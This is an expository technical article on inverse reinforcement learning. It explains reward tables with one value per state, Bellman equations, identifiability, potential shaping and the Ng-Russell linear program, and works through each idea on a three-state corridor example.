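# Reward tables in inverse reinforcement learning: one value per state, and the limits of the approach in large or continuous state spaces

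## Background: finite decision processes and inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. Given that record and a model of the agent's surroundings, an IRL algorithm looks for a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, such that the agent appears to be maximising the sum of those numbers over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward.

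People want to infer rewards from behaviour mostly because rewards are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer might award a point for any action that shrinks the difference in speed between the car and the traffic, and deduct a point for any action that widens it. But this reward doesn't account for merging at a safe distance, and adding that takes more tuning. Recordings of human drivers merging already exist, so one can try to infer the reward from them instead. Researchers have used IRL this way for helicopter manoeuvres and for predicting taxi routes, and Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also cite its use for navigation in Google Maps worldwide.

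### States, actions and values

The usual model of the agent's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent makes choices one step at a time. It consists of a finite set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$ (the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$), a discount factor $\gamma$ that is at least 0 and less than 1, and a reward function $R$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

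A reward can be attached to a state, to a pair of a state and an action, or to a whole transition. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) attaches rewards to states alone, on the grounds that observed behaviour usually gives little information about the worth of particular actions and that a richer reward would overfit, or fit accidents of the data.

A small example of a finite decision process is a corridor of three states, s1, s2 and s3, with two actions, left and right. Each action moves the agent one state in that direction with certainty, except that walls at the ends keep the agent in place if it moves left in s1 or right in s3. The discount factor is 0.9. The reward is 0 in s1 and s2 and 1 in s3, written (0, 0, 1).

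A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state or, if the policy randomises, gives a probability for each action there. The corridor has eight deterministic policies because each of its three states offers two choices. The policy "always right" matters most here.

How good is a policy? The answer depends on where the agent starts. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, with every further step of delay shrinking a reward by another factor of $\gamma$. If $x_t$ is the state after $t$ steps, then

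$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(x_t) \;\middle|\; x_0 = s,\ \pi\right].$$

Discounting keeps this sum finite. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, no value exceeds $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is ten times $R_{\max}$ when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

Under "always right", an agent in s3 bumps into the wall forever and collects a reward of 1 at each step, so the value of s3 is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent in s2 collects nothing now and reaches s3 one step later, so the value of s2 is 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent in s1 collects nothing until it reaches s3 two steps later, so the value of s1 is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

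Reward and value are easy to confuse. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a state with a low immediate reward can still have a high value if it tends to lead to states with high rewards. State s2, for example, has a reward of 0 and a value of 9. The formula counts the reward of the state the agent is in now. If the agent instead collected each reward on arrival, the values in the same corridor would be 9, 10 and 10. Either convention works if it is used consistently.

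Summing infinite series is no way to handle a larger problem. The Bellman equations avoid it by relating the value of each state to the values of its successors:

$$V^\pi(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^\pi(s').$$

In words, the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted average value of wherever the policy leads next. For s3 this reads V(s3) = 1 + 0.9 × V(s3), and solving it gives 10 again. There is one such equation per state and they are all linear, so one can solve them together. Writing the rewards and values as vectors and the transitions under $\pi$ as a matrix $T^\pi$, Ramachandran and Amir put the solution as $V^\pi = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1}R$. For a fixed policy, then, values are weighted sums of rewards. If the corridor's rewards are R1, R2 and R3, "always right" has the values

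- V(s1) = R1 + 0.9 × R2 + 8.1 × R3
- V(s2) = R2 + 9 × R3
- V(s3) = 10 × R3

and anyone can try out a different set of rewards by plugging it in, without simulating the agent again.

To compare actions one needs a second function. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ once, whatever the policy recommends there, and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^\pi(s').$$

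With the reward (0, 0, 1) and the policy "always right", the numbers are these:

| State | Value V | Q of moving right | Q of moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| s2 | 9 | 9 | 7.29 |
| s3 | 10 | 10 | 9.1 |

For example, the entry 9.1 is the reward of 1 in s3 plus 0.9 × 9 for stepping back into s2 and moving right from then on.

A policy is optimal if no other policy achieves a higher value from any state. A finite MDP with discounting always has at least one optimal policy, sometimes several. Checking a candidate against every rival would be hopeless in a big problem, but there is a shortcut. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the action it picks has the highest Q-value under that same policy:

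$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_{a} Q^\pi(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s.$$

"Always right" passes, since moving right has the larger Q-value in all three rows of the table.

To show that a policy is optimal, it is enough to check that no single departure from it ever helps, even though a rival plan could depart many times. Under this condition, undoing the last departure in a plan with finitely many loses nothing. The same is true of the departure before it, and so on until only the original policy is left. The result also holds for plans that depart forever, because discounting makes the effect of departures in the distant future arbitrarily small.

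Policy iteration uses the same test to find an optimal policy. In the corridor, we can start with "always left", whose values are 0, 0 and 1 in s1, s2 and s3. Moving right once has a Q-value of 0.9 in s2, against 0 for moving left, and of 1.9 in s3, against 1. In s1 the two actions tie at 0. The method therefore switches to right in s2 and s3, and the values become 0, 9 and 10. Moving right in s1 is now worth 8.1, against 0 for moving left, so the method switches there too. The result is "always right", which no further switch improves.

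Write $Q^*$ for the Q-function of an optimal policy. Getting from a reward to $Q^*$ takes a search of this kind. Bajgar and colleagues make use of the fact that the opposite direction is far cheaper, because the Bellman equation turns around into a subtraction:

$$R(s) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

For s3 and the action right, this is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, the original reward. An observer who knew the agent's Q-values could calculate the reward this way, but behaviour reveals only which action the agent took.

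### The inverse problem

In inverse reinforcement learning, an onlooker knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, but not the reward. The onlooker watches an agent, usually called the expert, that acts well under that reward. The task is to find a reward function that best explains the expert's behaviour, which in the corridor is always moving right.

In Arora and Doshi's definition, the onlooker sees either the expert's policy or a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated both cases and regarded demonstrations as the more realistic one. The difference matters even with three states, because a policy gives the expert's choice in every state, while a demonstration that starts in s2 records only a move right in s2 and then any number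 of moves right in s3, so it omits the expert's choice in s1.

Inferring a reward from behaviour also requires an assumption about how the two are related. If the expert might be acting at random, or trying to do badly, moves to the right are no evidence that anything good lies there. The simplest assumption is that the expert's policy is optimal. Weaker assumptions let the expert make mistakes, as long as better actions remain more likely than worse ones. Even when the expert is optimal and its policy is fully known, more than one reward fits the policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace this difficulty back to the paper that introduced inverse reinforcement learning.

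That paper is Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), from a conference on learning theory. As Ramachandran and Amir restate it, the problem is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. This is broader than the MDP version. An agent in an MDP sees the state directly, so a record of states already covers its sensory inputs, which need no separate measurement.

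Researchers studied the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. Control engineers design rules for steering physical systems, and they usually choose the rule that minimises some measure of cost, or performance index. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem of finding all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. Kalman derived explicit conditions for optimality in a narrow class of systems, with linear dynamics that do not change over time, a linear control law, a single control variable, measurable state variables, and a cost quadratic in its variables. Because Kalman sought all the indices, this early formulation already allowed that there may be more than one.

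Bajgar and colleagues call inverse optimal control essentially the same problem as IRL, studied by a somewhat separate community with different methods. Arora and Doshi distinguish the two more sharply, describing the target of inverse optimal control as a policy, a function from states to actions. That may fit some later work under the name, but it does not fit Kalman, who took the control law as given and looked for a cost function that would make it optimal. Bajgar and colleagues' description seems to fit this original formulation better.

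### Two aims: the reward or the performance

Ramachandran and Amir separate two tasks that involve inferring a reward. In reward learning, the goal is to know the reward itself. For example, a biologist may want to know what an animal is trading off when it forages, and a poker program plays better if it can estimate how much an opponent cares about money or favours certain hands. In apprenticeship learning, the reward is a means to acting well. Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). A person can demonstrate driving but would struggle to write down how to weigh its different demands.

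More recent papers keep this division. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes apprenticeship learning as inferring a reward that helps find a policy matching a human's behaviour, which is less demanding than inferring the human's actual reward. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) compares apprenticeship learning to children learning to run, who are not given a cost function but can watch someone who runs well. The goal in that paper is a policy that matches or surpasses the expert.

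An agent that only needs to perform well could copy the expert's actions directly, a method known as behaviour cloning, without inferring a reward. The standard reason to infer one, which Arora and Doshi credit to Russell, is that a reward transfers better than a policy when the surroundings change. Suppose the actions in the corridor are swapped, so that "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. An agent that has memorised "always right" then moves to s1 and stays there, and its values drop to 0, 0 and 1. An agent that has the reward (0, 0, 1) can plan again, choose "always left", and get back to 8.1, 9 and 10. The argument is good, but it assumes that the recovered reward is still a sound guide in the new surroundings, which a good fit to the old behaviour does not guarantee.

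The two aims also need different measures of success. For reward learning, the natural measure is the distance between the recovered reward and the true one. For apprenticeship learning, this measure can be badly misleading. If the true reward is (0, 0, 1) and a method returns (0, 0, 2), the answer is off by one unit in s3, but it leads to the same policy, so the learner performs just as well. Gammelli and colleagues note more generally that a learner can come close to the expert's performance even when the recovered reward differs from the true one.

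Counting the states in which the learner's policy disagrees with the expert's is not much better, because two learners that each disagree in a single state can lose very different amounts of reward. Suppose one learner goes wrong only in s1, where it moves left into the wall. Its values are 0, 9 and 10, so it loses all the reward when it starts in s1 and none when it starts elsewhere. Another learner goes wrong only in s3, where it steps back to the left and then shuttles between s2 and s3 forever. Its values are about 4.3, 4.7 and 5.3, a heavy loss from every starting state.

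For this reason Arora and Doshi prefer to compare values. Their "inverse learning error" is the size of the difference between $V$ for the expert's policy and $V$ for the learned policy, both computed under the true reward. Summed over the three states, it is 8.1 for the learner that errs in s1 and about 12.8 for the one that errs in s3. Computing it requires the true reward, so researchers can use it in experiments where they chose the reward themselves, but not with a human driver or a foraging animal, whose reward is unknown.

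## One reward value per state: what a table is and what it can express

If a reward depends only on the state and there are $N$ states, an observer who wants to know the reward must find $N$ numbers. A reward table lists these numbers as a vector $R$ whose $i$-th entry is the reward of the $i$-th state. The corridor's table is (0, 0, 1).

For a fixed policy, write $P$ for the transition matrix, earlier called $T^\pi$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ in one step. The Bellman equations then fit on one line, $V = R + \gamma P V$. Collecting the terms in $V$ gives $(I - \gamma P)V = R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the earlier formula for the values follows:

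$$V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} R.$$

This last step requires $I - \gamma P$ to have an inverse, which it always does when $\gamma$ is below 1, as Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*. If $(I - \gamma P)x = 0$ for some vector $x$, then $x = \gamma P x$. Each entry of $Px$ is a weighted average of the entries of $x$, so its absolute value is at most the largest absolute value in $x$. That largest value is therefore at most $\gamma$ times itself, which is possible only if $x = 0$. A square matrix that sends only the zero vector to zero has an inverse.

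For "always right" in the corridor, the two matrices are

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - 0.9P)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 8.1\\ 0 & 1 & 9\\ 0 & 0 & 10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second matrix holds the same weights on R1, R2 and R3, with one row for each starting state and one column for each state the agent may visit. Each weight is a discounted number of steps. For example, the 8.1 in the top right corner means that an agent starting in s1 spends 8.1 discounted steps in s3.

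The formula's matrix contains the policy and the dynamics, and its vector contains the rewards, so one inversion gives the policy's values for every table. Adding two tables adds their values, and adding a constant $c$ to every entry raises every value in the corridor by $10c$, which leaves all comparisons between policies unchanged. Q-values are also linear in $R$, so a given policy is optimal when the table's entries satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The tables that satisfy them form the feasible set.

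All this holds only while the policy stays fixed. An agent that starts in s2 can get at most 9 under the table (1, 0, 0), by going left, or under (0, 0, 1), by going right. Under the sum of the two tables, (1, 0, 1), it can still get at most 9, because it can't go both ways.

### Rewards on states, actions and transitions

If the reward also depends on the action, or on the whole transition, the number of unknowns grows quickly. With $k$ actions it is:

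| The reward depends on | Unknowns | Corridor | 16 states, 4 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| the state | $N$ | 3 | 16 |
| the state and the action | $N \times k$ | 6 | 64 |
| the state, the action and the next state | $N \times k \times N$ | 18 | 1,024 |

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that rewards on transitions add no generality in a single fixed MDP, because one can replace each of them by its average over the possible next states. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same reduction, but adds that a transition reward may be easier to specify when the transition probabilities are unknown. The averaged reward also depends on the dynamics. Suppose an agent gets 1 for stepping from s2 into s3. In the original corridor, the averaged reward for moving right in s2 is 1.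 If the floor becomes slippery and the step succeeds only half the time, it drops to 0.5.

Dropping the action, however, does limit what a reward table can express. For example, a state-action reward of 1 for moving right in s1, left in s2 and right in s3, and 0 for every other choice, makes that policy the only optimal one, but no state table can do this. Right is strictly better in s1 only if s2 has a higher value than s1, left is strictly better in s2 only if s1 has a higher value than s3, and right is strictly better in s3 only if s3 has a higher value than s2. These conditions cannot all hold, because together they require s2 to have a higher value than itself. The same contradiction rules out the reverse policy (left, right, left), while each of the corridor's other six deterministic policies is the only optimal policy for some state table.

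A state-action reward of 1 for the action a policy chooses and 0 for every other action makes any deterministic policy optimal in any MDP, so no such policy could count as evidence that the expert isn't maximising a state-action reward. Ramachandran and Amir restrict rewards to states to avoid overfitting, and this seems to be the danger they have in mind. Their other reason is that behaviour carries little information about the worth of actions, which a count by Cao and colleagues also illustrates. Even the exact action probabilities of a randomising expert supply only $N \times (k-1)$ independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to 1. A state-action reward has $N \times k$ unknowns, so $N$ of them remain free however long the observer watches.

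### Costs, errands and other hard cases

Some ordinary preferences are about actions. For example, the corridor could have a third action, "wait", which leaves the agent where it is. If s3 still gives a reward of 1 per step but each attempt to move carries a penalty of 5, the expert moves from s2 to s3 because the discounted reward of 9 exceeds the penalty. From s1, the trip takes two moves, with a discounted penalty of 9.5 and a discounted reward of 8.1, so the expert waits in s1 forever.

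A state table can fit this behaviour. For example, under (1, 0, 1.1), an optimal policy is to wait in s1, move right in s2 and wait in s3. But the table assigns a reward to s1, while the expert stays there only to avoid the journey. If moving no longer carried a penalty, the expert would leave s1 at once, but anyone relying on the table would expect it to stay.

No state table can express the expert's preference in s3, where waiting and pushing against the wall have the same result. Every state table therefore gives the two actions equal Q-values, but the expert prefers waiting by 5 points.

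A task such as "visit s1, then s3" is harder still to express, because rewards on actions and transitions can't capture it either. An agent that starts in s2 has to go left the first time it is there and right the second time. If the reward ignores history, both moves can be optimal in s2 only if they are equally good. Going straight to s3 is then as good as visiting s1 first, so the agent has no reason to visit s1.

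The usual remedy is to enlarge the state. If the state also records whether the agent has been to s1 yet, the corridor has five states, because an agent in s1 has already been there. Suppose the reward is 1 for "in s3, has been to s1" and 0 for the other four. An agent in s2 that has not yet been to s1 gets 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 by going left, and about 5.9 by going right first and turning back. Once it has been to s1, going right is best. A table of five numbers can therefore express what no table of three could. A penalty for moving can be handled the same way, by recording the last action in the state. The penalty then arrives one step late, so it is set to 5/0.9 to offset the extra step of discounting.

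Ramachandran and Amir used states of this kind in experiments with simulated adventure games. Each state recorded the agent's position and facts such as whether it held a key and whether a door was locked. Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the length of the table. The observer also has to know which facts matter. Without the record of visits to s1, the errand-runner's demonstrations look contradictory, because they show a move left in s2 and later a move right in the same state.

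Zhu and colleagues faced this problem with a simulated "greedy snake" on a 48 × 48 grid. Only one cell held a reward at a time, and when the snake reached it, a new one appeared in a random cell. They warn that fitting a single table to the whole record would probably return zeros everywhere, because the demonstrations conflict. They therefore split the snake's 2,022 actions wherever the reward moved and fitted a separate table to each segment. In every table, the largest entry was at the true reward cell, and the tables predicted 94% of the snake's actions. Including the reward's position in the state would have required about 5.3 million entries. However, the method was given the times when the reward moved, which someone would have to estimate in most applications.

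In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning one that may depend on the state, the action and the next state but not on earlier history. They prove this for tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set is optimal from the starting state and every other policy is worse. Their simplest example of a task that no Markov reward can express is "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

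A version of this arises in the corridor if we want "always left" and "always right" to be the only policies that are optimal from every state. Left and right must then both have the highest Q-value in every state. But a policy is optimal if it takes an action with the highest Q-value in each state, so any mixture of the two is also optimal, including the policy that moves back and forth between s2 and s3.

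Abel and colleagues also sampled random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, no reward could express some of the tasks, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that their proofs give counterexamples but don't establish exactly which tasks a reward can express. It derives exact conditions for when a reward can express tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent would be able to do.

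Some reward table always fits the expert's behavior, because a table of zeros makes every policy optimal. For inverse reinforcement learning, these results therefore matter mainly when interpreting the table. For example, an expert who always goes left on some days and always goes right on others would look indifferent between left and right.

### Recovering a table in a 16-state experiment

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) compared state rewards with state-action rewards. They generated random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions, in which the agent got a reward of 1 for any action in one particular state. Their algorithm trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from a learner's, improves the learner using the classifier's output as the reward, and repeats.

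The algorithm recovered the true reward up to a constant when it learned one value per state. When it learned one value per state-action pair, it recovered something close to the expert's advantage function, which is the Q-value of each action minus the value of the state. The researchers then changed the transition matrix and planned again with each reward. The state-only reward led to optimal performance, while the state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

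In the corridor, the advantage of moving right is 0 in every state, and the advantage of moving left is −0.81, −1.71 and −0.9 in s1, s2 and s3. Used as a reward, these numbers correctly make "always right" optimal. If the effects of the two actions are swapped, the action called "right" still has the higher reward in every state, but it now leads to s1 and keeps the agent there. The advantages include the long-run value of heading for s3 in the old corridor, so they transfer no better than a memorised policy, whereas the table (0, 0, 1) contains no information about the old dynamics.

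Later work supports the preference for state rewards. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) argues that they are less sensitive to the dynamics behind the demonstrations and therefore more useful for predicting behaviour under different dynamics. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a different algorithm and closely recovers a state reward on a 7 × 7 grid, where the true reward is the negative distance to a target.

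But recovery up to a constant depends on strong assumptions. The true reward must depend on the state alone. The expert must be a softmax expert, who chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their scaled long-run value. In this setting, that value includes a bonus for keeping choices random. The observer must also know the choice probabilities, because they show how much better one action is than another, while an expert who always takes the best action shows only which one is better.

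Suppose a softmax expert in the corridor, with a scale of 1, favours right over left by odds of 2 to 1 in s1, 6 to 1 in s2 and 3 to 1 in s3. The log odds in each state equal 0.9 times the difference in value between the two states the actions lead to. The odds in s1 therefore give V(s2) − V(s1) = 0.77, and the odds in s3 give V(s3) − V(s2) = 1.22. These differences determine the values up to a constant. The Bellman equation, with the bonus included, then gives the reward table (0, −0.08, 1.01), also up to a constant.

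The odds in s2 were not needed, so they serve as a check. Under any state table, they must equal the product of the odds in the other two states, and 2 × 3 is 6. An expert with odds of 3 to 1 in all three states would fail the check, so no state table could reproduce its behaviour exactly.

The dynamics also matter. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state, and they require that chains of links connect all the states. The corridor meets this condition, since s1 leads to s1 or s2 and s3 leads to s2 or s3. Cao and colleagues show that this condition is not enough. If there is only one action, all the states may be linked, but the expert never makes a choice and so reveals nothing about the reward.

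Their condition considers every way of assigning a number to each state so that, from any given state, all actions lead to the same expected number at the next state. An observer can recover a state reward up to a constant exactly when every such assignment gives all states the same number.

The original paper's proof that the algorithm recovers the reward assumes deterministic dynamics, but its 16-state experiment used random transition matrices. Cao and colleagues' condition helps fill this gap. With 16 states and 4 actions, the condition amounts to 48 equations in 16 unknowns, and for almost any random draw these should have only the constant solutions. The experiment therefore very probably provided enough information to recover the reward, although the proof did not guarantee that the algorithm would do so.

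Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose another condition, that the matrix $P - I$ for the expert's policy have rank $N - 1$. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that this holds naturally as the number of states grows. However, the argument for the condition assumes that the discount factor approaches 1. For any discount factor below 1, $\gamma P - I$ has full rank regardless of the dynamics, so Cao and colleagues' condition is safer to use.

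If the true reward depends on actions, watching one expert in one environment is generally not enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned from a single expert transfers to small changes in the dynamics. For arbitrary changes, its guarantee requires at least two experts observed under sufficiently different dynamics.

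### The table as a set of features

Many methods build the reward from features, which are known functions of the state. Abbeel and Ng, for instance, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features,

$$R(s) = \sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(s),$$

with unknown weights $w_j$. A reward table is the limiting case with one feature per state. Let $\phi_j$ equal 1 in state $j$ and 0 everywhere else. In each state only one term of the sum is then non-zero, so the reward of state $j$ is simply $w_j$, and the list of weights is the table.

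With fewer features than states, some tables can't be expressed. If the corridor's only feature is the number of steps from the left wall, every table has the form (0, w, 2w), which rules out (0, 0, 1). The benefit is that an observer who learns the reward of s2 also learns the reward of s3. With one indicator per state, every table is possible, but the reward of s2 doesn't restrict the reward of s3.

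## Which tables explain the behaviour, and choosing one by linear programming

An observer who knows the expert's entire policy can work out exactly which reward tables would make that policy optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell show that these are the tables that satisfy a single matrix inequality. Infinitely many tables satisfy it, so Ng and Russell choose one by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

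### The condition for optimality

We can simplify the notation by relabelling the actions so that the expert takes the same one, $a_1$, in every state. Let $P_a$ be the transition matrix for an agent that takes action $a$ in every state, so that $P_{a_1}$ is the expert's matrix.

1. The policy is optimal exactly when $a_1$ has the highest Q-value in every state, with $V$ calculated for the policy itself.
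2. The Q-value of an action is $R(s)$ plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state. $R(s)$ is the same for every action, so it cancels, and so does $\gamma$ as long as it is above 0.
3. Only the destinations are left to compare: $P_{a_1}V \ge P_aV$ must hold in every row, for every other action $a$.
4. Since $V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, the values can be replaced by the rewards.

The result is

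$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every } a \ne a_1.$$

Row $i$ compares $a_1$ with $a$ in state $i$. With $N$ states and $k$ actions, there are $N \times (k-1)$ inequalities, all linear in the unknown rewards. The steps also work in reverse, so any reward table that satisfies all the inequalities makes the policy optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) point out in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if every inequality is strict, the policy is the only optimal one.

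In the corridor, $a_1$ is "right" and the only other action is "left". Subtracting one transition matrix from the other and multiplying by the inverse gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0\\ -1 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 8.1\\ 0 & 1 & 9\\ 0 & 0 & 10\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.1 & 0.9\\ -1 & -0.9 & 1.9\\ 0 & -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of the result, multiplied by the table, must be at least zero. The middle row is the sum of the other two, so it adds nothing, and two conditions remain:

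- R2 ≤ R3
- R1 ≤ 0.1 × R2 + 0.9 × R3

Under the first condition, an agent gains nothing by stepping back from s3 into s2. The second condition comes from the choice in s1. An agent that pushes against the wall for one step before setting off collects R1 once more, but it delays the rewards from s2 onwards, which are worth R2 + 9 × R3. A one-step delay reduces that value by a tenth, so waiting is better only if R1 is larger than (R2 + 9 × R3) / 10.

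### Which tables pass

The "margin" in a state is how far its inequality is from failing. These are the margins in s1 and s3 for a few tables:

| Table | Margin in s1 | Margin in s3 | "Always right" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | optimal, like every policy |
| (5, 5, 5) | 0 | 0 | optimal, like every policy |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.9 | 1 | the only optimal policy |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | optimal, with a tie in s3 |
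| (0.8, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 1 | the only optimal policy |
| (0, −5, 1) | 0.4 | 6 | the only optimal policy |
| (1, 0, 1) | −0.1 | 1 | not optimal |

The tables that pass describe quite different agents, although the expert's behaviour is the same under each. Under (0, −5, 1), the expert accepts a penalty in the middle state to reach s3. Under (0.8, 0, 1), it gives up a decent reward in s1 for a slightly larger one further away.

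In this example, one formula describes the whole feasible set. Choose any number $c$ and any margins $m_1$ and $m_3$ that are not negative. The table

$$R = c\,(1,1,1) - m_1\,(1,0,0) - m_3\,(0.1,1,0)$$

then passes, and every table that passes has this form. Multiplying a feasible table by a positive number gives another feasible table, and so does adding two of them. The set therefore extends to infinity, and its members can be arbitrarily far apart.

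Constant tables fit any policy in any MDP, because an agent that gets the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer any destination. This affects a classification by Komanduru and Honorio, who treat each row of the inequalities as a point and ask whether some plane through zero has all the points on one side. They distinguish problems in which only the zero table fits, problems in which other tables fit but none makes the policy uniquely optimal, and problems in which infinitely many tables make it uniquely optimal. With rewards on states, the first kind can't occur, since constant tables fit too. The closest case is the corridor policy "right in s1, left in s2, right in s3", which only constant tables make optimal.

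### Reward shaping

Some of the ambiguity would remain even if the observer knew how the expert ranks every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which changes to a reward preserve the optimal policy. Multiplying by a positive number is one. Another is to choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

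to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Such changes are called potential shaping.

They are harmless because the additions cancel along any path. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(x_1) - \Phi(x_0)$. The second adds $\gamma\Phi(x_2) - \Phi(x_1)$, discounted by $\gamma$, which cancels the $\gamma\Phi(x_1)$ from the first. Over an infinite path, only $-\Phi(x_0)$ remains. The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount.

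For example, if the table (0, 0, 1) is shaped using the values 8.1, 9 and 10 as the potential, the new rewards are the expert's advantages, the kind of reward that transferred poorly in Fu and colleagues' experiment. The shaping term would be harmless under any dynamics if it were added to each transition. But a state-action table has to average it over the next states of the old environment, and those averages are wrong in an environment with different dynamics.

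The 1999 paper also proves the converse that, without further assumptions about the MDP, any other kind of change can make the new optimal policy suboptimal under the original reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens the results on when potential shaping is the only addition that always preserves optimal policies. It treats a decision process as a graph and shows that shaping acts as a gradient, which here is the difference in potential between neighbouring points.

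If the reward may depend only on the state, shaping must add the same amount for every action in a state, so all actions in that state must lead to the same average potential. In s1 the agent can stay or move to s2, so $\Phi$ must be equal in s1 and s2. In s3, the same condition makes $\Phi$ equal in s2 and s3. The potential is therefore constant, and shaping can only add the same number to each entry of the table.

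In some other environments, more tables explain the same behaviour. Suppose four states form a ring and the agent moves one place left or right at each step. With potentials (1, 0, 1, 0), both neighbours of any state have the same potential, so shaping adds (−1, 0.9, −1, 0.9) to the table without affecting any choice. Cao and colleagues' condition for recovering a state reward excludes cases like this.

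But the tables that explain the corridor behaviour can differ by much more than a constant and a scale. No shift or rescaling turns (0, 0, 1) into (0.8, 0, 1), and the difference matters if the expert becomes less patient. For a general discount factor γ, the condition in s1 is R1 ≤ (1 − γ) × R2 + γ × R3. At γ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 under both tables, so an expert with the first table still leaves s1, while one with the second stays there. Shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, but the observed behaviour shows only which policy comes first, and most of the ambiguity comes from the unknown order of the rest.

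### The linear program

Ng and Russell deal with this by adding preferences about what a good explanation looks like. They want the expert's policy to beat its alternatives clearly, and they want the rewards to be small and simple. Their program chooses the table $R$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{a\ne a_1}\Big[(P_{a_1}(i)-P_a(i))(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\Big] \;-\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}|R_i|$$

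subject to

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } a \ne a_1, \qquad |R_i|\le R_{\max} \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $P_a(i)$ is row $i$ of $P_a$.

The minimum selects the next-best action in each state, so the first sum adds up the margins by which the expert's actions beat their closest alternatives. Each margin is a difference between the values of the next states, and multiplying it by $\gamma$ gives the difference between Q-values. The bound $R_{\max}$ is needed because doubling a table doubles its margins, so without a bound there might be no best table. The second sum penalises the total size of the rewards, and a larger $\lambda$ tends to push more of them to zero.

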